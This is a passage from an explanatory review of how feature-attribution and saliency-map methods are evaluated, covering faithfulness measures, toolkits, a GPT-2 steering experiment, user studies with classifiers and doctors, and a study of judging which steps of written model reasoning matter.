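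Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts arise because a "faithful" explanation is one that makes an accurate claim about the model, but an attribution doesn't specify what its claim is. Highlighting "enjoyable" could mean that the word was necessary for the model's output or that it was sufficient. The attribution's numbers could also be predictions of how much the output would change. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight measures in a common form, which specifies the altered inputs, the response that counts in the explanation's favour and how to combine the results. For both comprehensiveness and the AOPC, that response is a fall in the score, and the two measures differ only in the inputs they compare.

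They therefore recommend choosing a measure that suits how the explanation will be used, and publishing the reasons for the choice. Their case study is a US rule requiring lenders who refuse credit to tell the applicant the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to find these reasons by comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile.

Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5.

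| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent enquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name late payments and enquiries. If the lender's figure for credit use was wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it, although correcting it would help the most. But ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one separately can also miss factors that matter. If either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so both score zero.

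Shanklin and colleagues leave that question open. They are more certain that the reference profile should be an applicant who only just qualified. One of the regulator's examples uses this comparison, which shows applicants where they fell short. The Wells Fargo researchers allowed for such a reference, but illustrated their procedure with a more favourable profile.

This account explains well why comprehensiveness and sufficiency can disagree without either being wrong. It explains the dummy maps less well, because random noise is not faithful under any sensible reading of an explanation. It also does not settle whether an altered input is too unusual to be a valid test. Shanklin and colleagues treat such problems separately, and a measure that suits its purpose can still have them.

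### What the toolkits standardise

Software toolkits have made the measures easier to apply. Stassin and colleagues used Quantus, which Hedström and colleagues published in 2022. Quantus provides code for many measures and groups them by the property they are meant to test, such as faithfulness, stability, simplicity or response to randomisation. In 2023, Hedström's team published MetaQuantus, which helps researchers work out which measures are reliable.

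OpenXAI, published by Agarwal and colleagues in 2022, includes two measures that resemble comprehensiveness and sufficiency but add random noise to features instead of deleting them. The prediction gap on important features (PGI) is the average absolute change in the prediction when noise is added to the k highest-ranked features. The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) is the same quantity for the remaining features. A good explanation has a high PGI and a low PGU.

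Two teams that use a shared toolkit with the same settings should get the same calculation. But users still have to choose the measures, the baseline or the noise, and the number of features to alter. Quantus offers black, white and two kinds of random baseline, and Stassin's results show how much depends on that choice. Computing time can also force compromises. Stassin's team used only ten random samples per image for the stability measures, and computing one of these measures for one attribution method still took about 22 hours with five jobs running in parallel. The team also had to change the output of the monotonicity measure, which originally gave only "true" or "false" and was almost always false.

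Stassin and colleagues advise researchers to repeat faithfulness measures with several baselines. Sarpong and Commey recommend using several different measures and reporting where they disagree. This is good advice for publishing results, but choosing a method by counting the measures on which it scores best would work poorly. With five deletion tests and one sufficiency test, for example, the count would mostly reflect performance on deletion tests.

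### A test inside a language model

Researchers also use attribution methods on the internal features of language models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents a model's internal activations as a combination of features from a large dictionary, with only a few active at a time. Many of these features respond to a recognisable topic or kind of word. Researchers usually label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, but this doesn't show how the feature affects the model's output.

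Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether attributions could fill that gap. They used GPT-2 Small, an old language model with 124 million parameters, and a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features for its seventh layer. Their procedure had four steps:

1. Run sentences from film reviews through GPT-2 and record the features' activations at the last token, the final word or piece of a word.
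2. Train a probe to predict from these activations whether the sentence is positive. A linear probe was right 76% of the time.
3. Score each feature's contribution to the probe's output with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input (measured from a baseline), and average the scores over 2,000 sentences.
4. Increase one feature at a time inside GPT-2, and record how much this changes the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. Researchers call this steering.

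They did this for 116 features and calculated two rank correlations. One, called importance, compares the size of a feature's attribution with the size of its effect. The other, called direction, also accounts for the signs. The second probe was a small neural network.

| Probe and score | Importance, last token steered | Importance, all tokens steered | Direction, last token steered | Direction, all tokens steered |
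|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, all three methods | 0.26* | 0.24* | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| Linear, probe's weight | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.41* | 0.36* |
| Network, SHAP | 0.28* | 0.21 | −0.16 | −0.01 |
| Network, Integrated Gradients | 0.28* | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.02 |
| Network, gradient times input | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.03 | 0.03 |

An asterisk marks results that remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The three methods share a row for the linear probe because they are mathematically identical there. Xie and Al-Moubayed count four significant results out of eight for that probe, but three of the four are the same result.

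The attributions therefore weakly predicted the size of a feature's effect but did not predict its direction. With the neural network probe, even the significant results for importance disappeared when the researchers steered every token. Steering only the last token is the fairer comparison, because the attributions describe only that token.

The failure on direction probably has more to do with averaging than with SHAP. For the linear probe, a feature's averaged score is

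weight × (average activation in the 2,000 sentences − average activation in 100 baseline sentences)

Both sets of sentences come from the same collection, so the difference between a feature's average activations on them should be close to zero, and its sign is largely due to chance. For example, a feature with a weight of 2 and average activations of 0.30 and 0.32 has a score of −0.04, even though increasing the feature makes the probe's output more positive. The weight has the right sign, and it predicted direction much better, with a correlation of 0.41.

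Scores for single sentences should avoid this problem, because a feature that is active in a sentence is usually above its average. When Xie and Al-Moubayed removed active features from 100 sentences, the correlation with the linear probe for direction was 0.14 for single-sentence scores and −0.31 for averaged scores. They also conclude that averaging destroys information about direction.

The correlations may also be low because SHAP explained the probe, while the interventions changed GPT-2. The researchers chose this design to learn what affects the language model's output. But if the probe relies on features that GPT-2 doesn't use to predict the next word, even a perfect explanation of the probe would fail the test. The experiment therefore tests the probe and the attribution method together.

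It clearly shows that agreement between methods is weak evidence of their faithfulness. With the neural network probe, the three methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, much more strongly than they did with the measured effects. All three methods explained the same probe with the same baseline, so any weakness in the probe affected all of them.

The number of features tested also matters. In a first run with 20 random features, SHAP's correlation with importance for the linear probe was −0.08. Over ten such draws, the correlation averaged 0.26 with a standard deviation of 0.18, and none was significant after correction. A team that tested only 20 features could have reached very different conclusions depending on which features it drew.

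Xie and Al-Moubayed also made pairs of sentences with a known difference, either by adding a short clause such as "it was" plus a sentiment word or by deleting the only sentiment word. GPT-2's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" moved in the expected direction for 70% of the additions and 77% of the deletions. SHAP ranked a changed feature above a randomly chosen one 79% of the time after an addition but 52% of the time after a deletion, hardly better than chance. They suggest that deleting a word changes many features slightly, so none stands out.

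## From 2020: whether attributions help people

Measures of faithfulness compare an attribution with a model, but people want attributions for tasks such as checking a diagnosis or catching a faulty classifier. Since about 2020, many more researchers have compared people's performance on these kinds of tasks with and without saliency maps.

People may like or trust a map, predict the model's answers better with it, or use it to make better decisions and find more faults. A map can help in one of these ways but not another. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), a review of 68 user studies of performance, cites earlier findings that maps often increased people's trust in a model without improving their results with it. People can even rate one explanation method higher but perform better with another. The studies below therefore measure what people did with the maps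 or, in one case, whether they would recommend the model.

### Predicting the model's answers

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether seeing maps helped people learn how a classifier behaves. Participants recruited online saw five images with the classifier's answers, and most groups also saw a map for each image. They then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new images without maps, and went through this cycle three times. Hiding the maps during the test matters because a map can reveal the answer without explaining it, as the highlighted punctuation revealed the model's errors in Jacovi and Goldberg's example.

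Each condition had about 30 participants, and each participant worked in only one. One group saw no maps, and a control group saw maps of the visually striking parts of each image, computed without the classifier.

The experiment used three classifiers. The first told wolves from huskies by the background, like the snow classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues had built. The second distinguished two families of leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart, and the third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. In the wolf and fox tests, the classifier got half the images shown wrong, so people couldn't do well by just naming the animal. The table gives the percentage of the classifiers' answers that people predicted correctly, averaged over the three tests. An asterisk marks a significant improvement over seeing no map.

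| Map | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Control, unrelated to the classifier | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Gradient | 65.6 | 84.8* | 60.0 |
| Gradient times input | 65.7 | 79.6 | 56.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1 | 83.4* | 58.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0* | 85.0* | 55.6 |
| Occlusion | 74.9* | 82.6 | 55.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5* | 82.6 | 53.7 |

Several methods helped with the wolves and the leaves, but none helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that this is because a map shows which part of an image the classifier relied on, but not what about that part mattered. If the classifier told the foxes apart by their ears, for example, the maps for both species would highlight the ears without showing whether size, shape or colour mattered. In support of this, the maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked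 more alike. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment covered only three pairs of classes, which differed in other ways too.

Methods that did better on the deletion test did not help people more, and if anything helped slightly less. Faithfulness may still matter, because the deletion test may have measured it badly. People may also learn less from a faithful map if it is too complicated to read. For the wolves and huskies, simpler maps (those that compressed to smaller files) were more useful.

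### Deciding whether the model is right

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, gave people a different job. Their 320 online participants looked at an image and a classifier's label for it, and decided whether the label was correct. Everyone also saw the classifier's confidence score. One group saw nothing else, and each of the others saw one of these aids:

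- a Grad-CAM map
- a map from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that gives the highest class score
- a map from an object detector that finds the main object without using the classifier
- the three most similar training images from the class that the classifier had chosen.

The researchers left out the gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP after a pilot study because these methods' maps were too noisy to be useful. The table shows the average percentage of correct decisions.

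| Aid | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Object detector | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, the similar images were significantly better than Grad-CAM or the object detector, and the three kinds of map did not differ significantly. The object detector's maps contain no information about this classifier, so people apparently gained little from the information about it in the other two kinds. On dog breeds, Extremal Perturbation and the similar images significantly reduced accuracy.

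These figures depend heavily on the choice of images. The classifier was right about only a third of them, and the researchers had altered another third to fool it. Someone who always answered "no" would have scored 67%, better than any group scored on dog breeds. Explanations tended to make people accept the label more often, which lowers accuracy when most labels are wrong. When Nguyen and colleagues excluded the altered images and weighted the rest by how often such cases occur, showing people similar images became the best aid for dog breeds. People who saw them were right 82.9% of the time, compared with 81.1% for the classifier alone, which accepted its own label whenever its confidence was high enough. People with a map or only a confidence score did worse than the classifier.

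Maps did better on ordinary ImageNet photographs. People who saw a map scored 6 to 8 points higher than the classifier alone, while people who saw only a confidence score did 4 points better than the classifier. But the 6 to 8 point range includes results for the object detector's maps, so the extra gain may have come from drawing attention to the object rather than from explaining the classifier.

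The researchers also checked whether automatic scores predicted how useful a map would be. For images the classifier got right, they compared people's accuracy with the pointing game and two measures of overlap between the map and a human-drawn box. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet the correlations were 0.15 to 0.22, and in all other cases they were between −0.12 and 0.07. These scores measure plausibility, so the weak correlations are a reason to distrust bounding boxes as a guide to usefulness, but they are not evidence about deletion tests.

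### Finding a fault that nobody has mentioned

People who inspect a real model may not know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. To confirm that a model relied on the cue, they added it to images the model had assigned to other classes. They called the model faulty if more than 85% of its predictions switched to the cue's class, and normal if fewer than 10% switched, whatever the cue and class.

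They then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Only some participants received a warning about possible misleading cues. Each participant saw either SmoothGrad maps, one of two other kinds of explanation, or only the classifier's predictions.

None of the explanations effectively revealed the fault to people who had not been warned. Even with a warning, only TCAV was effective, and only for visible cues. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user names.

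The choice of images can cause this failure even if the maps are faithful. A map can't highlight a hospital tag on an X-ray that has no tag, so a faulty model and a normal one may have similar maps for every image the inspector checks. Adebayo and colleagues therefore recommend using images that contain the suspected cue and computing the map for the class associated with it. But this requires the inspector to suspect the right cue. Adebayo and colleagues also found that maps could wrongly suggest that a normal model relied on a cue, which is harder to explain by the choice of images.

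Müller is more positive about this study and an earlier one, in which Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to assess five versions of a dog classifier. She reads the results as showing that people with maps were less likely to recommend a biased model and more likely to recommend a normal one, though they did not fully reject the biased model. So part of the disagreement is about how much lower people must rate a model before they count as having found its fault. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also argues that some explanation methods may be able to reveal unknown cues, and proposes a score for comparing how well different kinds of explanation do this.

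### Comparing maps with doctors' marks

Medical researchers have also compared maps with the areas of a scan that human experts consider abnormal. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, a paper on glaucoma, summarises two such comparisons on chest X-rays. In one, Arun and colleagues tested how well eight methods located pneumonia and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and concluded that the use of saliency maps in medical imaging needs more scrutiny. In the other, which tested seven methods on several networks, Grad-CAM did best, but the maps from all seven differed significantly from the human benchmark. *Saliency Map and Deep Learning in Binary Classification of Brain Tumours* also reports that every method tested on chest X-rays performed significantly worse than the human benchmark.

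As with bounding boxes, a poor match doesn't prove that a map is unfaithful, because the network itself may rely on something other than the abnormality. One network trained to detect hip fractures relied on the type of scanner. But a doctor who wants to locate an abnormality can't use a map that points elsewhere, whether the fault lies with the method or the network.

These comparisons also don't measure whether doctors make better diagnoses. Müller found that maps usually didn't help experts classify medical images. In a study by Sayres and colleagues, maps made doctors more accurate when a disease was present, but also led them to diagnose disease in normal images.

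### Which tasks maps helped with

Of the 68 studies in the review, 47 compared showing people maps with showing them no explanation. Of these, 26 found a benefit, 33 found no effect and 14 found harm. These counts add up to more than 47 because many studies had different results for different conditions. The counts don't show how large the effects were, and only about half of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis.

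Müller found the most consistent benefits when people looked for bias in a model. Maps also helped people learn how a model correctly told similar classes apart, and helped students learn to distinguish similar species when the maps were part of their training. In chess, one kind of map helped experienced players choose moves, but two others made them play worse. Maps did not help people understand why a model confused two similar classes, and there was no convincing evidence that they helped people classify images themselves.

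Her explanation, like that of Colin and colleagues, is that maps are useful when the task depends on knowing where to look. Maps helped people assess the model mostly when its answer was wrong, by exposing evidence it shouldn't have used. They helped people classify images only when the model was right, because a wrong model's map is likely to direct attention to the wrong place.

### Why a map may make no difference

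When people do no better with a map, the map may be unfaithful or just hard to read. In a study of bone fractures, more experienced radiologists did better with detailed maps than with coarse ones. Less experienced radiologists did better with ordinary heatmaps than with maps coloured red or blue according to whether there was a fracture.

The task may also be one that a map can't help with. In one study, people estimated the ages of faces equally well with normal maps and deliberately distorted ones. Presumably they already knew where to look, and the hard part was converting wrinkles into a number of years. Results from such a task can't show whether a map is faithful.

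A study can also be too small to detect a benefit. In the ImageNet experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, individual accuracy had a standard deviation of about 8 points. With 30 people in each group, the difference between two groups has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the study could easily have missed a benefit of 2 points.

Planted features could help separate these causes, because researchers would know which map is correct. They could show one group the correct map and another group the map from the attribution method. If only the correct map helped, the method would be at fault. If neither helped, the task, the display or the size of the study would be a more likely cause.

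### How many papers include a test with people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched titles and abstracts in Scopus, a large database of research papers. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, a field that includes much more than attribution methods. Of these, 253 also contained a phrase such as "human evaluation", "user test" or "end-user feedback". The team read those papers, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 (0.7% of the original 18,254) had tested explanations with people.

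This figure is best read as a minimum. The search terms didn't include "participants" or "user study", which is probably the most common name for such a test. The search would also have missed any paper that described its test only in the main text. Nauta and colleagues' review, by contrast, found that about one in five papers evaluated explanations with users. That review examined some 300 papers from leading AI conferences, whereas the Scopus search covered journals and preprints of every kind and included any paper that used the right keywords.

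Suh and colleagues reply that even if their figure were ten times too low, only 7% of papers would include a test with people. Some of the tests they found were also weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part, and many studies only asked participants whether they found the method explainable.

### Judging which steps of written reasoning matter

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people may take this text as an explanation of the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a reader can tell from the text which steps mattered. The readers were other language models, so the results may not apply to people.

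To measure a step's actual importance, the team had the original model finish its reasoning 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it:

advantage = P(same final answer, after the step) − P(same final answer, before the step)

They called a step consequential if it was very likely to have changed this probability by more than 10 percentage points. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake, and the two steps look almost equally important in the text. The first had no effect, but in the second the model found a sign error, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%.

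Only about 2% of the steps in the main experiment were consequential. Larger judges identified them better than chance, but even the best scored only about a ninth of the maximum possible given random variation in the measurements. Judges trained for the task did better, though mainly on reasoning that led to a wrong answer. Of the 0.5% of steps they rated most important, 55 to 60% were consequential when the final answer was wrong, but only 8 to 16% when it was right. Consequential steps may be easier to identify in reasoning that leads to a wrong answer because they are often the steps that state the answer.

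The models that wrote the reasoning were small, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and most of the problems were mathematical. The definition of importance also affects the result. Du and colleagues show that the advantage can be much smaller than the difference between taking a step and taking some other step instead:

difference from other steps = advantage / (1 − probability of taking the step)

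Suppose a model does a certain calculation 90% of the time, and reaches its usual answer 95% of the time when it does the calculation and 45% of the time when it doesn't. Before the step, the probability of the usual answer is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, so the step's advantage is only 5 points and it doesn't count as consequential. But doing the calculation rather than not doing it raises the probability by 50 points. A judge who called the step important would therefore be right only by the second measure.
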